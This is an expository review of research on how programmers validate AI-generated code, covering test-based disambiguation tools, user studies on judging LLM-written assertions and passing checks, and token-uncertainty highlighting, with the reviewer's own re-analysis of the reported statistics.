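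An error in the paper's introduction is a good argument for running tests. The introduction shows a finished function for this task above the approved test for "aa_bb". The function would fail that test because its pattern lacks a plus sign and so allows only one letter before the underscore.

The score ignores candidates that crash on a test, so it can rank an unhelpful test first. In one benchmark task, which was to calculate a ratio from the number of zeros in a list, the top-ranked test used an empty list. Of 80 different candidates, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, which gives a score of 8/11, or 0.73. The reference solution also crashes on an empty list, because it divides by zero, so the correct answer was "undefined" and the question removed no candidates.

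TiCoder can ask about a misunderstanding only if the candidate programs differ on it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a research agenda by one of TiCoder's developers, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, most people would expect 1, 2, 3, 4, but someone might want only the numbers that occur once, 1, 3, 4. If every candidate keeps one copy of each number, no test separates them and every test scores 0. Lahiri also notes that generating enough candidates to cover the plausible readings becomes expensive for large pieces of code.

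### Pass or fail, or the right output

TiCoder has two versions. In the pass/fail version, the programmer sees a complete test and judges it. In the other, the programmer supplies the expected output, and TiCoder removes every candidate that returns something else.

For a true-or-false function, rejecting a test gives the tool as much information as supplying the correct output, because if "True" is wrong the answer must be "False". For a function that returns a number, supplying the output gives more information. Rejecting a test whose expected output is 3 removes only the candidates that return 3, while supplying the correct output, 0, removes every candidate that returns anything else.

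Programmers who supply a test's expected output must work it out correctly themselves instead of relying on the model. This can be hard when the output is a large table, or when the test checks a condition after a series of operations, such as what remains on a stack. Pass/fail questions also work for such tests, but the programmer sees the model's proposed answer before forming their own.

### The experiment with 15 programmers

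Fakhoury and colleagues tested both versions with six people from industry and nine from academia. Lahiri later described all 15 as professional developers, which is an overstatement. Five of the 15 rarely or never used AI programming assistants.

The three tasks came from a set of beginner-level Python problems: the underscore function, finding the smallest missing number in a sorted list, and finding the largest product of an increasing run of numbers. Each task came with five candidate functions. Four were buggy ones written by GPT-3.5, and the fifth was the problem set's own solution, which the researchers adjusted where necessary. Participants had up to 15 minutes to say whether any candidate was correct, and which one. They could copy the code into their own Python environment and run it, but they couldn't edit the candidates or the request.

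In the control condition, participants saw all five candidates in random order. In the other two conditions, they first answered two questions about tests, and the tool removed the candidates that contradicted their answers. The researchers chose the tests so that people who answered correctly would still see three or four candidates. Each participant did one task in each condition. The researchers planned a Latin square, which pairs every condition with every task equally often, and randomised the order.

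| Mean | No tests | Pass/fail questions | Supplied outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct choice (0–1) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Cognitive load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Confidence (0–20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The improvement with pass/fail questions was significant (p = 0.001), but the improvement with supplied outputs was not. Cognitive load fell significantly in both test conditions (p = 0.007 and p = 0.012). Neither time nor confidence differed significantly. Answering the questions evidently didn't add much time overall, probably because participants had fewer candidates to examine afterwards.

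The averages don't fit a balanced design, since 15 right-or-wrong results can't average 0.84. The figures for correctness, time and cognitive load fit 15 judgements without tests, 13 with pass/fail questions and 17 with supplied outputs. The number of correct choices would then be 6, 11 and 11 respectively. Fisher's exact test comparing 6 out of 15 with 11 out of 13 gives p = .02, which is larger than the reported p-value but still significant.

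Some failures in the control condition came from incomplete checking. On the underscore task, three control participants each chose a different wrong candidate. One hadn't run any code, and the other two had written tests that didn't expose the bug. On the product task, two control participants tested only some of the candidates, starting from a guess about which was right. Time spent and correctness were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.016).

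### Better evidence or a shorter list

Participants who answered the questions correctly had seen two useful tests, but they also had fewer candidates left. A blind guess is right 20% of the time with five candidates, 25% with four and 33% with three. These participants would therefore choose correctly more often even if they ignored the tests after answering.

A rough calculation suggests how much. Suppose that control participants either knew the answer or guessed among all five candidates. To score 40%, they would have had to know it 25% of the time:

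0.25 + 0.75 × 1/5 = 0.40

The same people would score 44% with four candidates and 50% with three, so lucky guesses explain only a small part of the rise to 84%.

But few programmers guess blindly. Someone undecided between the right function and a near miss will choose correctly half the time, and every time once the tool has removed the near miss, even if they learned nothing from the test. On the underscore task, three people chose three different wrong candidates, which suggests that no single near miss misled everyone, though three people is a very small sample.

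The researchers could have separated the two effects by adding two groups, one that saw the shortened list without the tests and one that saw the tests beside all five candidates. The difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to use TiCoder, because the tool provides both, but it matters a great deal for tools that show test results for a single suggestion and have no list to shorten.

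The tests also helped participants understand tasks they hadn't written themselves. On the product task, people in the control condition struggled with the phrase "increasing contiguous subsequence". The interviewer answered their questions but avoided giving concrete examples, which participants in the test conditions got from the tests. One control participant had to make up the list 1, 2, 4, 1 to ask whether the product would be 1 × 2 × 4. A programmer who wrote the request would probably need less of this help.

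### When the programmer answers wrongly

In the missing-number task, the correct output is the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Half of the participants who had to supply the output wrote 3, the first gap inside the list. In the pass/fail version, the test already included 0 as the output, and everyone correctly approved it.

So the pass/fail test gave participants an answer that many might not have found alone. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that if the model had written 3, some participants might have approved that too. Participants rejected the wrong outputs on the underscore task, but those errors were easier to see, such as counting "Hello_world" as all lowercase.

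A wrong answer to a test does more harm than one badly chosen print statement. If the programmer gives the wrong result for any input, TiCoder removes every correct candidate, because a correct function returns a different result for that input. All the remaining candidates are then wrong. The programmer can still avoid overreliance by rejecting the whole list, but TiCoder has just shown them that these candidates agree with their answers.

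This accounts for much of the gap between the two versions. If the group sizes above are right, six people who supplied outputs failed. Four had given a wrong output, one on the underscore task and three on the missing-number task. The other two gave correct outputs but chose the wrong code on the product task. So 11 of the 13 people who supplied correct outputs chose the right code, the same as with pass/fail questions. Average confidence was also the same in both versions, so the people whose answers had removed the right function don't seem to have noticed.

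The risk of discarding the right candidates grows with the number of questions. If a programmer answers each question correctly with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that the right candidates remain after m questions is q^m. At 90% accuracy per answer, they remain after five questions only 59% of the time. Questions that divide the candidates well may also be the hardest to answer, since candidates tend to differ on edge cases. Fakhoury and colleagues consider an option to skip a question essential for practical use.

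### A simulated user who never errs

To test TiCoder on more tasks, the researchers replaced the programmer with each task's reference solution, which always gives the correct answer. They used 427 problems from MBPP, the source of the user study's tasks, and 164 from HumanEval, another set of short Python problems. For each problem, a model generated 100 candidates and 50 tests. The table shows how often the top-ranked candidate was correct for three of the seven models tested.

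| Model and benchmark | No questions | 1 pass/fail question | 5 pass/fail questions | 5 supplied outputs | Any of 100 candidates right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-32k, MBPP | 67.1% | 81.6% | 83.7% | 85.8% | 87.4% |
| text-davinci-003, MBPP | 49.2% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 86.9% |
| CodeGen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 21.4% | 32.8% | 52.3% | 68.3% | 76.2% |

The last column shows the upper limit, because removing candidates can't create a correct one. With GPT-4-32k, one question produced most of the possible gain. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of about 46 percentage points within five questions, but its full results for the seven models average 33 points with supplied outputs and 26 with pass/fail questions.

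Fakhoury and colleagues call these results an upper bound, because real people make mistakes and can't answer some questions in a reasonable time, such as what the 100th prime number is. In the table above, supplying outputs always does at least slightly better in simulation, because it removes more candidates. It did worse in the user study because people supplied wrong outputs, so the simulation can't show which version a person should use.

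The researchers also compared TiCoder with putting tests directly into the prompt. Given all of a problem's validation tests, GPT-4-32k solved 80.9% of the MBPP tasks at the first attempt, slightly fewer than TiCoder did after one question. But TiCoder ran its candidates and discarded those that failed, while the prompted model's answers were not filtered. At least one of the prompted model's first five attempts was right for 91.6% of the tasks, so filtering them with the same tests would probably have put it ahead of TiCoder.

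### Examples without a list of candidates

A newer experiment comes closer to separating the value of examples from that of a shorter list. Prasad, Austen and colleagues built a tool called PICK, described in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026). It works with languages simple enough for a computer to calculate exactly where two expressions differ. One is regular expressions, the notation for text patterns used in the underscore example.

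PICK shows users two short texts at a time, and they say whether the pattern should accept each one. Every answer counts for or against all the candidates. PICK drops a candidate after two votes against it, so a single mistake can't remove the right one. If people judge each text correctly 90% of the time, the right candidate survives five judgements 92% of the time under this rule, compared with 59% if one mistake eliminates it. Wrong candidates also last longer. Users can answer "unsure" and revise earlier answers.

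The researchers recruited 150 people online and divided them into three groups of 50. The control group chose from a list of four regular expressions without classifying any examples. The other two groups classified examples, one with the candidate expressions visible and the other without ever seeing the expressions.

| Task | Chose from a list | Examples, candidates visible | Examples, candidates hidden |
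| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words of a's and b's with b in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates (no right candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

Both example groups did significantly better than the control group on the first and third tasks. The group with hidden candidates also did better on times. On the first task, 19 control participants chose an expression that accepts only words of even length. It looks right but rejects "aba", and a person who saw that word would probably notice the problem. None of the 13 regular users of the notation in the control group got both the first and third tasks right.

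Hiding the candidates made no significant difference, and people who never saw a list can't have benefited from a shorter one. This is good evidence that examples are easier to judge than this kind of code. It doesn't show how well examples would work alongside a programmer's ordinary tools, because the tool gave the control group no examples. Python functions are also harder to compare than regular expressions, and PICK's method of calculating differences doesn't extend to them.

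No candidate was right for calendar dates, so Prasad and colleagues counted participants as correct if their answers eliminated all four. But careless answers can also eliminate all four. In pilot rounds, when one vote was enough to remove a candidate, many participants eliminated every candidate even on tasks that had a right one. The two-vote rule reduced this problem, but the score for dates may still include some participants who reached the correct outcome by making mistakes.

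### Multiple-choice questions

Barnaby and colleagues tried to make the questions easier to answer. Their tool, Socrates, groups candidate programs by behaviour and describes each group in words. For a program that processes a table, it might ask whether several rows for the same user should become one row per user, become one row per user and date, or stay as they are.

It looks for questions that remove many programs whatever the answer:

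guaranteed share removed = 1 − (largest group / all candidates)

A question that splits the candidates into four equal groups is guaranteed to remove 75% of them, while a yes-or-no question can guarantee at most 50%. Socrates also penalises complicated questions, since an even split doesn't help if developers can't understand the question.

In a study with 18 computer science students, each participant answered both multiple-choice questions and questions that asked for the output on a particular input:

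| Type of task | Correct answers, multiple choice | Correct answers, supplied outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transforming tables | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| Transforming nested data | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Editing images | 88.2% | 57.9% |
| Searching images | 92.3% | 57.8% |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% |

The overall difference was significant (p < 0.001). Multiple choice makes lucky guesses more likely, but with four options this can't explain much of the gap. If everyone who didn't know the answer had guessed, participants would still have known about 85% of the answers. Response times were similar overall. Multiple choice was significantly faster only on tables, where participants otherwise had to type the output.

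These percentages are for individual questions, and errors accumulate. If each mistake eliminated the right program, the earlier formula gives a 54% chance that it would remain after five questions with multiple choice, and an 11% chance with supplied outputs. Barnaby and colleagues report that Socrates found the right program in all 157 of their benchmark tasks, but their simulated user always answered correctly, as in the TiCoder simulation.

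### Design questions before the code exists

The experiments above concern small functions or expressions. On a larger project, developers would soon tire of a tool that asked about every generated test. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, suggests comparing targeted questions with approval of every test, to see how reducing interruptions affects the number of missed errors. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (2026) describes a planned experiment in which participants refine a set of tests and never write the code directly, but has no results yet.

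*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that asks the developer about the design instead of the tests. Before a coding agent changes anything, Aporia asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether authors should be able to see who reviewed their paper. It keeps the answers in an editable list and turns each one into a set of tests, which the agent runs on its own code.

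Fourteen programmers each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, a standard coding agent. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tasks were to add access rules and a way of assigning reviewers to a conference website. Afterwards, without looking at the code or the site, participants described the rules their version enforced. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described conflicted with the code, compared with 12.1% for Claude Code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, although the code let those users open any paper's PDF.

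Kasibatla and colleagues report p < 0.001 for this difference, but their analysis treated the roughly 11 rules in each description as independent results. One person's errors are probably correlated, which would make the true uncertainty larger. The measure reflects participants' understanding, not whether they accepted suggestions. Cognitive load didn't differ significantly.

The tests themselves probably contributed little to this better understanding. Eleven of the 14 participants said they didn't always engage with them, and one found them too wordy to verify. Participants rated the list of decisions 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and the tests 3.3. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of the questions. Most participants still checked the finished website by hand, though five used the generated tests to decide what to check.

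## Judging generated assertions and passing checks

TiCoder and Aporia give programmers short pieces of evidence to judge, such as a test or a design rule, so they have less code to read. This helps only if people judge such evidence more reliably than they judge code. Several TiCoder users supplied wrong outputs without losing confidence, which gives some reason to doubt that they do. Lahiri argues that generated tests and assertions are the way to make AI-written code reliable, but notes that only the user can decide whether a generated assertion is right.

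A postcondition covers every input, so one line can replace many tests that each cover a single input. It is also more abstract than a test, which may make it harder to judge.

### Correct, incorrect and incomplete assertions

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, use the example of a function called `common`, which should return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], it returns [2, 3]. Language models wrote these two postconditions for it, in which `l1` and `l2` are the lists and `ret` is the function's result:

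```python
# Correct
assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))

# Incorrect
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

A postcondition is correct if it never raises an error when the function returns the right result. The second assertion is incorrect because it rebuilds the expected answer from `l1` without removing repeats. If `l1` is [1, 1, 2] and `l2` is [1, 4], the function should return [1], but the assertion compares this with [1, 1] and raises an error.

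A postcondition can also be incomplete, which means that it lets some wrong results through. Here is how the two assertions treat three possible results for those lists:

| Result | Is it right? | Correct assertion | Incorrect assertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [1] | yes | passes | raises an error |
| [1, 1] | no | raises an error | raises an error |
| [] | no | passes | passes |

Both assertions accept an empty list, so even the correct one is incomplete. Expert reviewers also missed this gap in an almost identical specification that Lahiri describes. They had labelled it "strong" before an automated check showed that an empty list satisfied it. The fix was to also require that every shared element appear in the result.

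The extreme case is `assert True`, which is correct for any function and useless. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, therefore score a correct postcondition by the wrong programs it catches:

bug-completeness = wrong versions that trigger an error / all wrong versions tried

A language model wrote many versions of each function, and the wrong ones were used to test the postconditions. At best, GPT-4 produced correct postconditions for 96% of the problems, and correct postconditions caught 81% of the wrong versions on average.

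### An experiment with 86 programmers

Kaufman and Murali took 26 short Python functions from this work, each paired with one correct and one incorrect postcondition generated by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They left out assertions that were trivial, very long or wrong only in their syntax. Their 86 participants came from US universities and software companies, and two-thirds were professional developers. Each judged ten assertions in an online questionnaire that showed the function, its description, the assertion and, in most cases, a comment explaining the assertion. Participants had to assume that the function was right and decide whether the assertion described it correctly. They also rated how completely it described the function and how confident they were.

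| | Correct assertions | Incorrect assertions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judged correctly | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Average time when the judgement was right | 103 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Average time when the judgement was wrong | 108 seconds | 97 seconds |

The difference in accuracy was significant (p < 0.001), in an analysis that allowed for differences between people and between functions. Average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not the participant judged it correctly. Participants' confidence was therefore no guide to their accuracy, but the ratings can't show exactly how overconfident they were, because a rating of 4 doesn't translate into an expected success rate. Neither programming experience nor experience with writing assertions predicted accuracy.

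Participants spent about 26 seconds longer when they caught an incorrect assertion than when they wrongly accepted one. Careful people may catch more errors, or people who suspect an error may spend extra time confirming it. In the second case, telling everyone to slow down wouldn't help much.

Kaufman and Murali pre-registered hypotheses only about the comments. They noticed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions during the analysis, so that result is exploratory, as are their findings on which assertions are hardest and how people reason about them. The paper reports 737 judgements, although 86 people judging ten assertions each would make 860. The researchers dropped 18 of the 737 for taking under 20 seconds.

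The experiment shows that people often misjudge assertions, but it can't show whether assertions are easier or harder to judge than code, because no group judged code without assertions. Participants could compare the assertion with a function they knew to be right, which made the task easier than real validation. But they hadn't chosen what the function should do, and they worked in a questionnaire instead of a code editor, both of which made it harder.

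### Discrimination and the lean towards accepting

Participants accepted 73.9% of correct assertions and 51.0% of incorrect ones. With the formulas for discrimination and response bias, that gives:

d' = z(0.739) − z(0.510) = 0.640 − 0.025 = 0.615

c = −½ × (0.640 + 0.025) = −0.333

Participants discriminated weakly between correct and incorrect assertions and leaned moderately towards accepting them. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions and caught 49% of the incorrect ones, which made them right 61% of the time on an even mix. With the same d' and no lean, they would be right 62% of the time on each kind. Removing the lean would therefore hardly change their overall accuracy, but they would catch more incorrect assertions and accept fewer correct ones.

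The lean also varied a great deal between functions. Kaufman and Murali published results for five of them, three with very large gaps between the two assertions and two with very small gaps:

| Function | Accepted the correct assertion | Accepted the incorrect assertion | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `common` | 92.3% | 90.0% | 0.14 | −1.35 |
| `has_close_elements` | 76.9% | 82.4% | −0.20 | −0.83 |
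| `match_parens` | 18.2% | 17.6% | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| `choose_num` | 61.1% | 40.0% | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| `any_int` | 82.4% | 25.0% | 1.61 | −0.13 |

For `common`, 92% of participants recognised the correct assertion as correct, but only 10% recognised the incorrect one as incorrect. The 92% doesn't reflect much understanding, because participants accepted almost every assertion they saw for this function. For `match_parens`, they rejected almost every assertion, correct or incorrect. They told correct assertions from incorrect ones well only for `any_int`. The percentages are based on very few people (92.3% and 10.0% are consistent with 12 out of 13 and 1 out of 10), and the researchers picked these functions for their unusual results, so a repeat of the study would probably produce less extreme figures.

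Half of the assertions in the experiment were incorrect, which is far more than a good model would produce. If only one in ten were incorrect and people accepted assertions at the same rates as in the experiment, they would accept 665 correct assertions and 51 incorrect ones out of every 1,000. They would reduce the share of incorrect assertions from 10% to about 7%, but they would also discard 235 correct ones.

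Newer models write better assertions. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports conditions logically equivalent to an expert's for 106 of 110 programs, after automatic checks had sent failed attempts back to the model. However, *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) cites studies in which models struggled to specify even the short HumanEval problems, though they can solve most of them. Better models make wrong assertions rarer, but there is no obvious reason to expect people to spot the remaining ones more easily.

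Kaufman and Murali hadn't predicted the gap between correct and incorrect assertions, but it is probably real, because a 2012 experiment found the same pattern. In *Understanding User Understanding*, Staats, Hong and colleagues asked 30 students at two Korean universities to judge conditions that a tool had inferred from runs of Java programs. Depending on the program and university, the students misjudged an average of 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct conditions and 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect ones. The difference was significant at both universities (p = 0.038 and p = 0.004).

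Staats and colleagues had expected a difference because they reasoned that a person either thinks of a counterexample or accepts the condition, so an incorrect condition is accepted whenever its counterexample is hard to think of. For example, one inferred condition was that reading the top of a stack returns null only if the stack is empty. This is false, because a program can also put a null value on the stack and read it back, but it seems obvious. The researchers were surprised that the students rejected so many correct conditions, which the theory doesn't explain.

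### Comments as an aid

A plain-English comment might help when assertions are hard to read. Kaufman and Murali compared four kinds of comment (exact, under-specified, over-specified and incorrect) with no comment. For the correct `common` assertion, the exact comment described a sorted list of unique elements found in both lists. The under-specified comment omitted uniqueness. The over-specified comment added that each element must appear exactly once in each list, and the incorrect comment added some requirements and omitted others.

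The researchers predicted that comments would improve accuracy, depending on their quality, but found no significant improvement, even from exact comments. Comments took time to read (p = 0.022). The average judgement took about 94 seconds without a comment, 105 with an incorrect one and 115 with an exact one, with the other two kinds in between.

Under-specified comments were the most worrying kind. Participants who saw them reported more confidence than those who saw no comment (4.25 against 3.99, p = 0.005) but were less accurate (54.3% against 62.7%). The paper doesn't report that difference in accuracy as significant. It does report a significant difference between under-specified and exact comments (p = 0.037), but the researchers didn't correct for the ten pairwise comparisons possible among five conditions. The evidence that under-specified comments raise confidence is therefore stronger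 than the evidence that they cause mistakes.

Exact comments didn't help because an exact comment on an incorrect assertion only restates the wrong condition in English. The reader still has to notice that this condition differs from what the function does, and the comment adds no evidence about that.

Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, blame a different weakness, that a freely written comment can omit the detail in which code departs from the request. Their tool translates code into English largely by fixed rules and asks the user about lines that may not match the request. In a study with eight people, it led to more correct programs than a tool based on ordinary comments. As in Tang and colleagues' experiment, however, every task started from faulty code. Given Kaufman and Murali's result for exact comments,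 the questions may well have helped more than the faithful translation.

### Matching clauses and looking for counterexamples

To see how people reach their judgements, Kaufman and Murali asked ten more programmers to think aloud about the five functions in the table. Each person judged three incorrect and two correct assertions, all with exact comments. In 31 of the 50 judgements, the participant started from the English description or comment and then read the code to confirm it.

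Many participants checked whether each requirement in the description had a counterpart in the assertion. This works well when the assertion omits a requirement. The incorrect assertion for `any_int` left out the requirement that all the numbers be integers, and participants could see that it was missing. This check works badly for `common`, because the incorrect assertion appears to contain everything. "Sorted" matches `sorted`, "common" matches `value in l2`, and "unique" seems to match `ret.count(value) == 1`. But that last clause counts repeats in the result, while the repeats that cause the error come from `l1`.

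A counterexample can show that an assertion is wrong. Participants used one in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected an error and used the counterexample to confirm it. They rarely looked for counterexamples to assertions that seemed right, which is when people accept wrong assertions.

Participants who thought aloud relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of their 50 judgements, and 7 of those 12 were wrong. They made only 4 mistakes in the other 38. Overall, 78% of their judgements were right, compared with about 61% in the main experiment. Explaining their reasoning may have made them more careful, but there were only ten participants and five specially chosen functions, so the difference could have other causes.

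The main experiment also tested whether people notice incompleteness. Participants tended to rate correct assertions as more complete when their bug-completeness scores were higher, and Kaufman and Murali conclude that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness. But the correlation was only 0.18, so a programmer can't rely on this intuition to judge whether a particular assertion has a gap such as the empty list.

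### What a passing check proves

Once a programmer has approved an assertion or test, a computer can check the code against it. A passing check means that the function's result met the stated condition for every input the check covered. But the programmer wants to know whether the function gives the intended result for every valid input. As with runtime values, the check may have missed the inputs that matter. The condition may also not match what the programmer intended.

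More thorough checking solves only the first problem. As Lahiri explains, tests cover a limited set of inputs, assertions left in a running program check each input as it arrives, and a mathematical proof covers all possible inputs. But a version of `common` that always returned an empty list would satisfy both of the assertions above on every input, so it could be proved to satisfy them and still be useless.

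The condition is also less independent of the code if the model that writes it has read the code first. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often this lets wrong code pass. For each programming-contest problem, they gave three models the requirement and a C program, without revealing whether the program was correct. The models wrote formal conditions, and a verification tool tried to prove that the program met them. People had written all the original programs, 500 correct and 903 incorrect.

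| Model | Correct programs that passed | Incorrect programs that passed | Ratio of the two rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 (25.2%) | 33 of 903 (3.7%) | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 of 500 (15.6%) | 69 of 903 (7.6%) | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 (14.6%) | 83 of 903 (9.2%) | 1.6 |

The ratio shows how much a pass should raise a programmer's confidence that the program is right. If half of all programs are wrong before the check, passing conditions written by GPT-5.5 raises the chance that a program is right from 50% to 87%, while passing conditions written by GPT-5.4-mini raises it only to 61%. A pass is therefore evidence that the program is right, but its strength depends heavily on who or what wrote the conditions.

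Wang and colleagues sorted the wrong passes into those where the condition was too weak to expose the error and those where the model had copied the program's mistake into the condition. Copied mistakes were more common for all three models and accounted for 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 wrong passes. A failed check was weak evidence of a bug, because about three-quarters of the correct programs also failed with GPT-5.5. Often the condition was malformed or the tool couldn't complete the proof. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so these rates may overstate the problem in normal use.

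Testing a condition against known examples is one way to find out that it is wrong. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* shows several postconditions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for the same program. The verifier accepted the program against all of them, although some were wrong, and only the tests exposed the wrong ones.

### What people do after a check passes

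In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 Python programmers each used a coding agent to complete six short tasks, such as adding up members' charges. They could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Before they could hand in a task, the code had to pass a hidden set of checks. Participants were told that these checks covered only basic functionality and that passing them did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

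The agent's code was correct in two of each participant's six tasks. In two others, it had a blatant fault that failed the checks, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent fault that passed. Excluding the programs that failed reduced the share that were wrong from two-thirds to one-half, but a pass gave no information about the silent faults.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had a usable result, or 39%. Success depended strongly on the task:

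| Task | Silent fault | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 |
| List the members attending each class | Drops people who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Uses the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Build a queue from a waiting list | Uses the first request in the list instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
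| Merge duplicate tags | Leaves "HIIT" and "hiit" separate | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

Most participants did not simply stop at the pass. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did some further checking, which usually wasn't enough. Dissanayake and colleagues used recordings, messages and test runs to work out how far each attempt got:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
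| --- | --- |
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the faulty one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the fault in another way | 2 |

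In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence of the fault. For the charges task, a useful test was an approved charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not have revealed the fault. A test with a cancelled charge sounds relevant, but it would have passed despite the fault.

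When participants did produce evidence of a fault, they recognised the fault in 30 of 35 cases. Kaufman and Murali's participants recognised only about half of the incorrect assertions. The comparison is rough, because people who ran a test that exposed the fault may already have suspected it. But it fits Prasad and colleagues' finding that people judged concrete examples better than they judged regular expressions. A wrong balance on one bill is probably easier to spot than a wrong condition covering all bills. A tool that asks people to approve an assertion might do better to show results that the assertion would accept and reject, such as the empty list for `common`.

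Confidence was again a poor guide to success, as participants rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which they missed or failed to fix the fault. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for the faults they fixed and 3.49 for the others (p = 0.023). They also spent longer on the tasks in which they succeeded, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though some of that time went on the repair. Experience seemed to matter, unlike in Kaufman and Murali's experiment. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

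The experiment doesn't show that the passing result caused people to miss faults, because nobody worked without the checks. The paper also gives no figure for how often participants damaged or distrusted correct code, so readers can't calculate d'.

Participants improved after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second (p = 0.009 after allowing for differences between tasks). They did some further checking on about 92% of tasks in both rounds, so the improvement apparently came from better checks, not more frequent ones. Practice could explain part of it, because the study had no comparison group without feedback.

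A visible failure may also have made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a task with a blatant fault, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between (p = 0.046). The second figure comes from only six people, too few to establish how quickly the effect fades.

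## Highlighting uncertain code

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, most people who missed a silent fault had never tested the requirement that the code violated. A hint about where to look might have helped them, and some tools give one by shading parts of a suggestion, much as a word processor underlines possible spelling mistakes. This requires a measure of doubt for each piece of code, which every language model produces as it generates text.

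### Two meanings of uncertainty

A language model writes code one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word, a number or a bracket. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, based on the request and the code so far, and picks one. The picked token's probability is called its generation probability. If this is low, the model could easily have written something else.

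The programmer wants to know something different, which is whether the token will have to change before the code does what they want. The chance of that is the token's edit likelihood. An invented function shows how far apart the two can be:

```python
def countdown(start):
    steps = [i for i in range(start, 0, 1)]
    return steps
```

Given 3, this should return 3, 2, 1. The last number inside `range` is the step, and counting down requires −1. With 1, Python returns an empty list. Plausible figures for two of the tokens (also invented) might be:

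| Token | Generation probability | What else the model might have written | Edit likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `steps` | 0.15 | `numbers`, `result`, `values` | 2% |
| `1` | 0.85 | `-1` | 95% |

A tool that shades tokens with low generation probabilities would mark the variable name, which is correct, but not the wrong constant, because the model gave the constant a high probability. The name has a low probability only because many other names would work equally well. The same thing happens wherever a function can be written correctly in several ways.

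Generation probability gives some indication of where errors are. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement* (2025) cites a study of several models in which high-uncertainty tokens were significantly more likely to be wrong. This is an average, so many uncertain tokens could still be harmless, and models could still generate many errors with high probability.

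### Thirty programmers and three faulty suggestions

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of highlight with 30 employees of a large US technology company. Half had used Python for more than five years, and 16 had never used an AI completion tool.

Each participant repaired three suggestions from Codex, an OpenAI model, with up to ten minutes for each. One suggestion had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens with low generation probabilities, and one had highlights from an "edit model", which marked the tokens that programmers were most likely to change. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks and which highlights went with which task. They set the thresholds so that both methods shaded about the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters across the three tasks. The two methods picked out very different things:

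| Task | Faults in the suggestion | Marked for low generation probability | Marked by the edit model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ugly Number: does a number have only 2, 3 and 5 as prime factors? | Syntax from another language, the wrong function name, an unnecessary block | Correct code such as `def`, but not the obvious errors | The errors and the unnecessary block |
| Base 7: write a number in base 7 | An extra "0" in every answer | Correct code such as `if`, `else` and `return` | Only the "0" |
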